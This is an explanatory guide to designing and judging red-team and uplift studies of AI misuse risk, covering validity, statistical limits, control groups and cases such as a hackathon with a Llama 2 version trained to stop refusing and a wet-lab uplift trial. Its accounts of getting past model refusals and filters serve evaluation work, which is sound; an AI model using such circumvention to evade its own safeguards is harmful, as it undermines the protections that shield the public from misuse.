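# How to design and judge red-team exercises on AI misuse risk

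## What a misuse red-team exercise is and what validity means

A red-team exercise on AI misuse is a study in which people play the attacker to find out what an AI system would help an attacker do. The participants may be biologists, security specialists or people with no relevant training. They work with a chatbot or a similar system toward a harmful goal, or toward a safe task that requires the same skills, and researchers record how far they get. Most published exercises deal with biological weapons, and a smaller number with cyberattacks.

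Developers and governments now act on the results of red-team exercises. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, that laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations, and that leading developers have committed to risk thresholds that rest on such evidence. A badly designed exercise can therefore help a dangerous system reach the market or keep a harmless one off it.

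### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in the early 19th century, with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). People on the red side looked for ways a plan could fail, a job that planners tend to do badly for themselves.

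The method spread to computer security in the 1980s. Majumdar and colleagues credit the US National Security Agency with the first such teams, which simulated attacks on classified systems and reported the weaknesses they found. In 1997 the agency played the enemy in Eligible Receiver, a Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. Other organisations hired outside specialists, known as "tiger teams", to test their defences in a similar way.

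*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on how attackers might exploit AI, suggested applying red teaming to AI. The practice spread with chatbots. OpenAI enlisted more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Later that year, more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to get large language models to give harmful answers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes both events and adds that the meaning of "red teaming" remains unclear.

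Part of the trouble is that a successful attack on a chatbot proves less than a successful attack on a network. A security team that breaks into a network has shown that the network was open to attack. But when a chatbot gives a worrying answer, the person who receives it may be unable to act on it, and an ordinary web search might have turned up the same information.

### Three activities under one name

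People now use "red teaming" for at least three kinds of work, and each supports a different conclusion.

In open-ended probing, specialists question a model for hours or days, following up and changing direction in response to its answers. This makes the method good at finding risks that nobody had thought to list. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, call this a test of plausibility, meaning whether the system can do the harmful thing even once. They distinguish it from performance, which is how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does it compared with other tools. As a cautionary example, they describe a June 2023 exercise in which MIT students asked a chatbot about agents that could cause a pandemic and got alarming answers. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, but nobody had checked whether the students would have done as well with a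 search engine. Goldstein and Sastry therefore judge that any conclusion about biological risk would have been premature.

Probing that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed at elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability through good prompts, tools and repeated attempts).

In safeguard testing, testers try to get past a model's refusals and filters to see whether these controls hold. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the work plan of an international group of evaluators that the security nonprofit helped convene, such a test provides evidence about those controls in that configuration, but none about whether the underlying model lacks dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses every dangerous question may still be able to answer all of them. Developers therefore often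 run capability tests before adding safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes for biology.

Uplift is the change in people's performance on a task that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated alternative. A human uplift study measures it with a controlled experiment that compares people who have the system with people who do not. In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute said the alternative should be existing tools, such as internet search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) find in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that ordinary red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include a baseline of what motivated people can do with conventional tools. Uplift studies address this gap, though they are slow and expensive.

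All three activities are red-team exercises in the broad sense, because somebody plays the attacker in each. But usage varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments on AI access, reserves "red-teaming" for adversarial probing and treats controlled experiments as a separate method. The Frontier Model Forum's catalogue of published evaluations lists a 2024 RAND study of large-scale biological attacks under both headings. Because the label is a poor guide to what an exercise can show, readers have to look at the design.

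A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators put to the model itself, with no human user involved. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and they allow comparison across models. Some use people, but only as graders. Google, for instance, had experts judge the answers of one of its Gemini models to 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The experts didn't try to accomplish anything with the answers, so their judgments don't show what a person could have done with them.

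### The terms in a harmless example

Suppose a washing machine maker earns much of its income from repairs and fears that chatbots will soon let owners do without its technicians. It could give a chatbot a written exam on washing machines (a benchmark) or ask a senior technician to quiz the chatbot for an afternoon (expert probing). But neither method would show how many owners could now fix their own machines.

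The company first needs a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they have and which route they take. Here the "attacker" is an owner with no training and a household toolkit who wants to avoid the service fee. The route is to find the fault, buy the part and fit it. A threat model matters because an improvement at one step may not change the outcome. If the company sells spare parts only to licensed technicians, even a chatbot that diagnoses faults very well poses little danger to its business. NTI makes the same point about biology, where higher scores on knowledge tests may be weak evidence of added risk if materials, hands-on skill or laboratory capacity still limit the attacker.

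The company then recruits 400 untrained owners for an experiment and gives each of them a machine with the same broken pump, the necessary part and three hours. A lottery assigns 200 owners to work with internet access and a chatbot, and the other 200, the control group, to work with internet access alone. Random assignment makes this a randomized controlled trial, or RCT, and means that the two groups should differ systematically only in whether they have the chatbot. If the owners had picked their own group, the handier or more eager ones might have chosen the chatbot more often, and the company could not have separated their skill from the chatbot's help.

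In the control group, 60 of 200 owners (30 percent) repair the machine, compared with 90 of 200 (45 percent) in the chatbot group. The estimated uplift relative to internet search is 15 percentage points.

Uplift can be negative, although the word suggests improvement, as when a chatbot confidently names the wrong part. For that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids the term as a main label. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer and keep it only because the field has settled on it.

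### Four ways for the conclusion to fail

Validity is the degree to which a study supports the claim someone bases on it. The usual division into construct, internal, external and statistical conclusion validity comes from psychology. García-Pérez (2012), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity*, traces it to work by Campbell and Stanley that Cook and Campbell later extended. The four kinds form no hierarchy, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) stresses. A study can therefore do very well on one and badly on another, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. In the washing-machine trial, any one of the four can fail while the other three hold.

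Construct validity is how well a study's tasks, groups and scores represent what the researchers claim to measure. If the company saved money by dropping the machines and having each owner write a repair plan for technicians to mark, the chatbot group would win easily, because chatbots write fluent, orderly plans. Even if the lottery was fair, the sample was large, and the result would very likely recur with other owners and other faults, the company would have measured how well owners write plans instead of how well they repair machines. *Principles and Guidelines* describes such a result as "a credible answer to the wrong question". This is a serious risk in misuse research, where the real task is usually off limits and researchers have to use a substitute.

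The choice of control group can also make a trial measure the wrong construct. If the company had barred owners in the control group from using the internet, the trial would have measured how much a chatbot helps people who have no other source of help, and few owners are in that position.

Internal validity is how far a difference between the groups can be attributed to the AI system. Suppose 80 of the 200 control owners secretly use a chatbot on their phones, and it helps them as much as it helps everyone else. The 120 who don't use one would be expected to make 36 repairs, at 30 percent, and the 80 who do would also be expected to make 36, at 45 percent. The expected total for the control group rises from 60 repairs to 72, or 36 percent, and the apparent uplift falls from 15 points to 9. The task, the people and the arithmetic are all sound, but internal validity is weaker because the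 control group includes people who used a chatbot.

Dropout can do worse damage. Let 80 frustrated control owners go home early with their machines still broken, while everyone in the chatbot group stays. If the company counts only those who finished, the control group's score is 60 out of 120, or 50 percent, and the chatbot seems to have made people worse at repairs. (*Principles and Guidelines* gives a similar example but has the direction reversed, stating that the loss of the weakest control participants inflates the apparent effect of AI. It shrinks it.)

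A trial can also be accurate about what happened in it and still mislead the people who use it. External validity is how far a result carries over to other people, tasks, models and times. The 15-point result holds for untrained owners with a broken pump and the chatbot available that spring. By autumn, the company may be deciding about machines with faulty circuit boards, and its customers may be using a much stronger chatbot. The trial was sound, but it did not cover that situation. Any experiment on human subjects faces this problem, but few test a treatment that changes as fast as AI models do, and a study of one model may appear after its successor is already in use.

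External and construct validity are not always easy to tell apart. If the company had recruited engineering students and described them as ordinary owners, one critic might object that the sample does not represent the group in the claim, and another that the result will not carry over to that group. García-Pérez mentions that critics found the distinctions somewhat fuzzy from the start. For someone judging a study, noticing that the participants were students matters more than deciding which type of validity the problem falls under.

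Statistical conclusion validity is whether the data and analysis support the stated inference about the size or existence of an effect. Suppose the trial had only 20 owners, and 3 of 10 succeeded without the chatbot and 5 of 10 with it. The company's analyst finds no statistically significant difference and reports that chatbots do not help. That conclusion does not follow, because results from so few owners are compatible with anything from the chatbot lowering the success rate by about 20 percentage points to raising it by more than 50. The trial measured real repairs in a fair comparison, on the people and machines the company cares about, but it lacked statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists.

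The opposite mistake is finding an effect that does not exist. An analyst who compares the groups on 12 outcomes in each of 4 subgroups runs 48 tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, between two and three of them should appear significant on average even if the chatbot has no effect. Checking the results after every batch of owners, and stopping as soon as a difference looks significant, also raises the rate of false alarms. García-Pérez considers this loss of control over error rates the true breach of statistical conclusion validity, and prefers to treat low power as a design fault. Both faults matter in misuse research because a false alarm can hold back a useful system and a missed effect can be mistaken for evidence of safety.

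## Stating the claim the exercise is meant to test

An exercise's validity depends on the claim it is meant to test, so organisers should write that claim down before they recruit participants or choose a task. Discussions of AI misuse tend to conflate four claims: that misuse is possible, that the participants did not achieve it, that AI raises the chance of success by a given amount, and that the real-world risk is at a given level. Evidence that settles one may have little bearing on another.

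### Four claims and the evidence each needs

The claim that misuse is possible means that at least one person can reach the harmful goal with the AI system under stated conditions. One success proves this if someone competent confirms it, so the study doesn't need a control group or a large sample. But the claim doesn't cover how often people succeed or whether they needed the AI system at all.

The claim that participants did not achieve misuse means only that everyone in the exercise failed. Readers usually want to draw a conclusion about the AI system from it. For that, they need to know how many people tried, how skilled they were, how long they had, how well they used the model, and whether the graders would have recognised a success. Even then, they can only put an upper limit on the success rate.

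A claim that AI raises success by a given amount, such as the 15 percentage points in the washing-machine trial, is a claim about uplift. Testing it requires a control group, and usually far more participants than a demonstration does.

A claim about real-world risk depends on facts that no exercise can supply: how many people want to cause the harm, how many of them would turn to AI, whether they could complete every other step, and how much damage would follow. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that such a claim requires both a sound threat model and a robust test of it. They point out that in biology, getting information is only an early step in a long process.

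A large uplift on one step of an attack can add little to the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has three steps, and unaided attackers have a 40, 10 and 5 percent chance of passing them, respectively. The whole attack then succeeds once in 500 attempts. If AI doubles the chance of passing the first step to 80 percent, an exercise on that step will find an uplift of 40 percentage points. But the whole attack will succeed once in 250 attempts, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. Whether two extra successes per 1,000 attempts are tolerable depends on how many attempts there are and what each success would do. The calculation assumes that people who needed AI for the first step do as well on the later steps as people who didn't, though they would probably do worse.

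### What one success proves: the Nth Country Experiment

The best-known existence proof by a small team is the Nth Country Experiment, which predates AI misuse research by decades. In spring 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, set out to learn whether a country with limited resources could design such a weapon from published information alone. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation in Washington, has published the project's declassified records.

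The laboratory gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. They could use open literature, computers and unclassified technical help, but had to avoid classified material. Their supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, because they could have inferred from a weapons expert's raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. Few later exercises have guarded so carefully against accidental hints.

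After about three person-years of work, the team submitted a final design for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told them that a device built to their design would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

The experiment therefore established that three capable physicists could produce a credible design without secret information. This would be true even if ten other teams had tried and failed.

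It established much less about how likely such an outcome was. One team was too few to estimate a success rate. The physicists were also not typical. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not, and noted that these three ranked in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They knew from the start that a bomb could be built, which the scientists of the Second World War did not. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, where they noticed some "possible security leaks" despite the rules.

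No one built the weapon, either. The National Security Archive describes access to fissile material as the main barrier to proliferation, and according to the laboratory's own report, the necessary production plant would cost about $60 million and need several hundred people to run it. Two reviewers at the laboratory questioned how well the team had played its part. The physicists had picked the harder of two designs partly because it was the more interesting problem, but a government might have cared more about quick results.

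The laboratory expected the work to take one year, but the three-person team didn't complete its first full design until towards the end of 1965. If the organisers had stopped on schedule, they would have recorded a failed attempt, which would have counted as evidence that the task was too hard.

### What failures prove: an upper limit

Failures can never prove that success is impossible, but they can make a high success rate implausible. Let *p* be the true probability that a team of a given kind succeeds under the conditions of the exercise. One team fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* teams work independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5 percent:

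(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For 12 teams with no successes, it gives 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22 percent. If the true rate were any higher, 12 failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call 22 percent the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval. It is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, not an estimate of the rate.

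Organisers can also rearrange the formula to plan how many attempts an exercise needs. To show that the rate is below some value *p*, they need at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) attempts, all unsuccessful. To show that it is below 1 percent, they need 299 attempts.

| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
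| 3 | 63% | 97% |
| 12 | 22% | 89% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 5% |

Small samples can therefore rule out high rates but are little use for ruling out low ones. In an example from Carter and Woolson, up to 31 percent of patients on a certain cancer drug lose some hearing, and researchers want to know whether an added treatment protects them. If seven patients receive the treatment and none loses any hearing, the researchers can say with 90 percent confidence that the rate is below 31 percent. Misuse research usually has to rule out much lower rates, because a 1 percent success rate could be alarming if the harm were large enough. At that rate, an exercise with 12 teams would see no successes about nine times in ten.

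A success in a small sample is equally weak evidence about the rate. If the true rate is 1 percent, 12 teams still have an 11 percent chance of producing at least one success. That success proves that misuse is possible, but it gives the organisers no grounds for calling it easy.

The formula also depends on conditions that exercises often violate. The sample size has to be the number of independent attempts, so 12 teams of three people count as 12, not 36. Teams are also not independent if they share a room, a coach or a bad set of instructions. If there is a 50 percent chance that a flawed briefing made success impossible for everyone, the chance of seeing no successes is at least 50 percent, no matter how many teams take part or how easy the task would have been with a good briefing.

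The limit also depends on how reliably graders recognise workable plans. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007), a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Similar questions apply to red-team exercises. If graders recognise only 80 percent of workable plans, the limit for 12 teams rises from 22 to about 28 percent.

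Finally, the limit applies only to the kinds of people, tasks and models that the exercise sampled, and to the working time it allowed. Results from twelve student teams with one afternoon each are not direct evidence of what a team of specialists could do in a year.

### Counting hours instead of attempts

In safeguard testing, a tester may try dozens of variations in an afternoon, so it is often unclear what counts as one attempt. Hours are easier to count. If successes occur at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the probability of none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). Setting this to 0.05 gives *r* = 2.996/*T*, or about 3/*T*.

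Engineers use the same calculation for machines that have not yet broken down. In a worked example from the reliability handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, a system runs for 800 hours without a failure, so engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails no more than once every 267 hours on average. If testers attack a chatbot's safeguards for 800 hours without getting through, the equivalent limit is one success per 267 hours of attack. Even at that limit, 1,000 people who each tried for an hour could expect three or four successes between them.

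Even this limit is too optimistic if attackers learn. A constant rate means that the tenth hour of work is no more productive than the first, so 100 testers working 8 hours each are equivalent to one tester working 800. Suppose nobody can get past a safeguard without 20 hours of practice. Testers with 8 hours each will always fail, however many there are. The organisers can make 3/*T* as small as they like by hiring more people, but a single attacker who keeps going for a week will still get through.

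NIST's handbook has a separate model for rates that change over time. In one example, a system under improvement fails 10 times in 1,500 hours, an average of once every 150 hours. Because failures become rarer during the test, the model gives an interval of about 310 hours between failures by the end. Attackers may instead succeed more often over time, in which case an average over the test period would understate the rate they eventually reach.

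Attempts stop being independent when attackers share methods. Once one attacker posts a method that works, others don't have to find it again and may be almost certain to succeed within the first hour. Developers can lower the success rate again by fixing the weakness, but the earlier test hours then apply to a system that no longer exists. A limit of 3/*T* is best read as applying to one configuration, attacked by people like the testers, for about as long as each tester worked, before anyone shared a working method.

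### Two demonstrations from 2023

The first widely discussed exercises on chatbots and biological weapons aimed to show that misuse was possible. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the MIT classroom exercise that Goldstein and Sastry criticised. Three groups of three or four people without a scientific background had one hour to question several chatbots. Each group then reported what it had found, and the paper is based on these reports.

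Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as researchers credibly identify such agents, even to people with little or no laboratory training. They described their method as "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", and its only replication was across three groups. No participant tried to carry out any laboratory work, and Soice and colleagues acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic. The exercise showed that novices could collect relevant-looking information in an hour, and the conclusion about wide access went well beyond that finding.

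A few months later, some of the same researchers organised a hackathon with 17 participants, from complete novices to graduate students in biology. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, report that each participant questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 side by side for one to three hours. One had its normal safeguards, and other developers had trained the second to stop refusing. Participants openly stated their pretend harmful intentions and could also search the web. The organisers then compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information an attacker would need.

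No participant obtained everything on any route through the checklist, although one came close. If these are treated as 17 independent attempts, the upper limit on the success rate for that mix of people is 16 percent. Yet the organisers, who knew what to ask and could spot false answers, got all the key information for one complete route from the unrestricted version of the same model in under an hour. The participants' failure therefore reflected their limited knowledge and time as well as the limits of the model.

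The hackathon compared a model that refuses with one that doesn't. That comparison supports a claim about safeguards, namely that people who can alter a model can make it answer requests it would otherwise reject. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody attempted the task with the internet alone. The classroom exercise had the same gap, which Peppin and colleagues describe as the lack of a "critical baseline". *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an online critique, traced the biological-risk citations in a policy paper on open models. It found that the evidence, apart from statements by the developer Anthropic about data outsiders could not see, rested on a single experiment without a control group.

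Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection and said they were not claiming that the information was unattainable elsewhere. They argued that chatbots save people from searching many pages, explain difficult material to non-experts and help them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that this ease affects what people try to do. They were chiefly concerned with future models, which they expected to be more capable and to make fewer factual errors.

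This is a reasonable case for running a quick demonstration early, which can alert developers to a danger while a controlled study is still months away. A forecast about future models can also hold even if current ones don't beat a search engine. But the claim that chatbots make the work easier is a comparison with web search. If it is true, people with a chatbot should get further in the same time than people with only web search, and an internet-only group would have tested that. The demonstrations gave good reason to run this test, but they don't show how it would have turned out.

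### Plausibility, performance and observed use

These claims correspond to the first two stages of Goldstein and Sastry's framework. A claim that misuse is possible belongs to the first stage, plausibility, and a claim about uplift belongs to the second, performance. The third stage, observed use, covers whether people actually use the system for the harmful purpose.

Evidence that a misuse is plausible can be indirect. If a system can do something close to the harmful task, and modest improvements such as further training might close the gap, evaluators may treat the misuse as plausible to leave a safety margin. They have to use their judgement to decide how close is close enough.

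Researchers can test some performance claims in the real setting, though they can't do this with a biological weapon. Goldstein and Sastry cite an experiment in which researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators letters, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often, which suggests that someone could use AI to fake public opinion.

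Evidence of observed use comes from companies that monitor their own systems, journalists and other investigators, and incident databases. For each case, researchers ask who used the system, what for and how often. The answers can show that a threat model is wrong. Goldstein and Sastry recount that US analysts in the 1980s feared public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals who used encryption to hide.

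Observed use is the most direct evidence about real-world risk, but it is incomplete. Attackers hide what they do, and the cases that investigators find may differ from the ones they miss. An absence of known cases is also weak evidence about the next model, or about people who have not yet thought of using one. Waiting to observe a rare catastrophe would defeat the purpose of assessing its risk. A claim about risk therefore has to combine all three kinds of evidence with explicit assumptions about what remains unknown.

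### A template for a testable claim

A claim is testable when a reader can tell which result would count against it. The following sentence has a slot for each thing that organisers need to specify:

The claim should specify which people, with what resources and how much time, achieve what outcome using which model version with which safeguards. It should also state how the outcome is judged, and either how often these people achieve it or by at least how much their success rate exceeds that of people with a specified alternative.

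Take an exercise on a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one because it needs similar skills. The organisers could fill in the template in three ways:

- **Possibility:** At least one two-person team of biology graduates, with 40 hours, internet access and a named model with its safeguards off, produces a plan for the proxy task that two independent experts judge workable. One such plan proves the claim.
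- **Upper limit:** Fewer than 5 percent of such teams produce a workable plan. If no team succeeds, the organisers need at least 59 independent teams to support this with 95 percent confidence.
- **Uplift:** Such teams produce a workable plan at least 10 percentage points more often than similar teams with internet search alone. This needs a randomized control group.

A claim about real-world risk needs more than one sentence of this kind. It would also have to include the number of likely attackers, their chances of success at every later step and the harm a successful attack would cause, with a source for each figure.

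Organisers should also record in advance which result would make them withdraw the claim. For the uplift claim, that result could be a confidence interval entirely below 10 points. For the possibility claim, no number of failures would be enough, which is a good reason not to make it the only claim an expensive exercise tests.

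## Choosing the comparison group and the measure of uplift

Uplift is relative to an alternative, so organisers have to choose what the control group may use. They also have to choose whether to express the gap between the groups as a difference or a ratio. Depending on these choices, the same performance can look alarming or negligible.

### Possible comparisons

The usual control group has internet access but no AI. Comparing it with a group that has both shows what AI adds to the tools people had before chatbots. This comparison suits claims about the effect of AI as a whole, but it is less useful for a decision about one new model, because an attacker who can't get that model may use another.

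Giving a control group an older model shows what the new one adds. In April 2026, Anthropic reported such a comparison in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a difficult virology procedure, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each plan contained. The 12 people who used the new model averaged 4.3 failures, against 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. But an earlier group using a still older model, Claude Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this task, or differences in the people and conditions may explain the result, and the averages can't show which. An older model makes a fair control only if organisers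 randomly assign people to the two models and test both groups in the same period under the same rules.

A chain of such comparisons can also hide a large change. Suppose novices succeed 10 percent of the time with the internet alone, and each of five successive models adds 3 points. Each trial against the previous model shows an uplift of only 3 points, which may look tolerable, but people with the fifth model succeed 25 percent of the time. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Anthropic's system card avoids it by defining uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. However, trials can only approximate that baseline, because today's participants have since spent three years using chatbots.

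Another possible control is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. This comparison measures what a new model adds for someone who can already download a capable model and strip out its refusals. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know this, because withholding it achieves little if a free alternative helps just as much. But the risk may be high even if the new model gives no uplift over the open-weight one, because the open-weight model may already help substantially with misuse.

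Comparing novices who use AI with human experts shows whether AI has brought the novices up to expert level. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. Only the comparison with other novices measures uplift, because the experts differed from the novices with AI in training as well as in access to AI. The comparison with experts still gives outsiders a sense of how well the novices did with AI.

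Organisers can also give AI to both experts and non-experts. In September 2026, Anthropic described an exercise in which five teams of PhD biologists and people skilled in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell specialist plans from generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. But every team used AI, so the exercise does not show how wide the gap would have been without it.

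A cheaper method is to ask experts to judge the model. Anthropic's red-teamers rate a model from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The raters imagine the comparison instead of running it, so the score depends on how well they can guess what they would have learned from a search or a colleague.

### Risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio

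Let *p*₀ be the success rate in the control group and *p*₁ the success rate in the group with AI. Researchers use three measures to compare them, all borrowed from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness and its rate is therefore a "risk":

- Risk difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀
- Risk ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀
- Odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

The odds of success are the number of successes per failure. A success rate of 25 percent means one success for every three failures, or odds of one third.

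| Success rate without and with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 20 points | 5 | 6.3 |
| 50% and 70% | 20 points | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Multiplying the risk difference by the number of people who attempt the task gives the number of extra successes. If 1,000 people attempt it, AI adds 200 successes in each row of the table.

The risk ratio is more useful when the task is one step of a longer attack. If AI doesn't change the chances of success at the other steps, a ratio of 5 at one step means the whole attack is five times as likely to succeed. In the three-step attack of the previous section, a 40-point gain at the first step raised the whole attack's chance of success by only 0.2 points, but the risk ratio was 2 in both cases.

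A ratio can mislead readers who don't know the rates behind it. If the 4.16 reported by Zhang and colleagues is a ratio of success rates, it could describe a rise from 5 to 21 percent or from 20 to 83 percent. The ratio also depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. A rise in success from 5 to 25 percent cuts failures by about a fifth, from 95 to 75 percent. A rise from 50 to 70 percent cuts failures by two fifths, from 50 to 30 percent, so it looks like the larger effect when researchers count failures and the smaller one when they count successes.

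The odds ratio does not have this problem, because swapping success and failure simply gives its reciprocal. It also has no ceiling, whereas a risk ratio cannot exceed 2 if half the control group succeeds. Statistical models often use odds ratios for these reasons, but readers tend to mistake them for risk ratios. If the success rate rises from 50 to 70 percent, the risk ratio is 1.4 and the odds ratio is 2.3, so anyone who reads the odds ratio as "more than twice as likely" overstates the effect. The two measures are close only when success is rare. For a rise from 1 to 2 percent, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02.

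If a report gives both success rates, readers can calculate whichever measure they need. Organisers should still pick their main measure before they see the results, so they can't choose the one that looks most or least alarming.

### How the Active Site trial worked

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest uplift trial so far in a physical biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results.

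The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid (pipetting), keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the "core" sequence, a proxy for building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

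The team told participants what to achieve but left them to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked, although some tasks opened only after they had finished an earlier one or reached a certain date. The laboratory was fully equipped, so the trial did not test whether a novice could acquire materials or set up a workspace.

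An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI plus the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose freely among the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, were off, so the trial tested what the models could contribute without them, and the filters can't explain the result.

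Neither group could send emails, use chat apps or post in online forums, although both could read old forum posts. These rules kept outside help from blurring the comparison, but they also left the comparison group with less help than novices without a chatbot have in real life, where they can ask strangers online. If AI mainly replaces that kind of advice, the trial could overstate what AI adds.

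The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, two couriers with no other role in the assessment collected them, and staff mixed samples from both groups before testing. After the trial ended, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because participants had received too little material to meet the original one. Because of the blinding, nobody making this decision knew which group it would favour.

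### What the trial found

The preregistered primary outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) achieved this. The table gives the results for every task, with odds ratios based on the same counts.

| Task | Internet only | AI plus internet | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
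| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 points | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 points | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 points | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 points | 1.54 | 1.65 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 points | 1.58 | 1.65 |

The choice of measure changes which task AI helped with most. It was cell culture by risk difference and RNA quantification by risk ratio. Only 13 people in total succeeded at RNA quantification.

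For the primary outcome, the risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The interval is wide because few people succeeded, far fewer than the team assumed when planning the sample size. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

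Measured as a difference, the interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points. A regulator who had decided beforehand to act on a gain of 10 points could conclude from this trial that the models had not reached that threshold, but one who had decided to act on a doubling could not rule out a doubling. The result surprised many specialists, whose predictions are the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

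Cell culture gave the clearest sign of uplift. The 13.6-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059 on a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI). People with AI also finished about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants with near-complete attendance, 79.7 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 62.5 percent of the control group, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). But counting only the people who kept attending can distort the comparison, as dropout did in the washing-machine trial. Hong and colleagues conclude that AI improved cell culture. The evidence leans that way, though cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes and the team did not correct for testing several.

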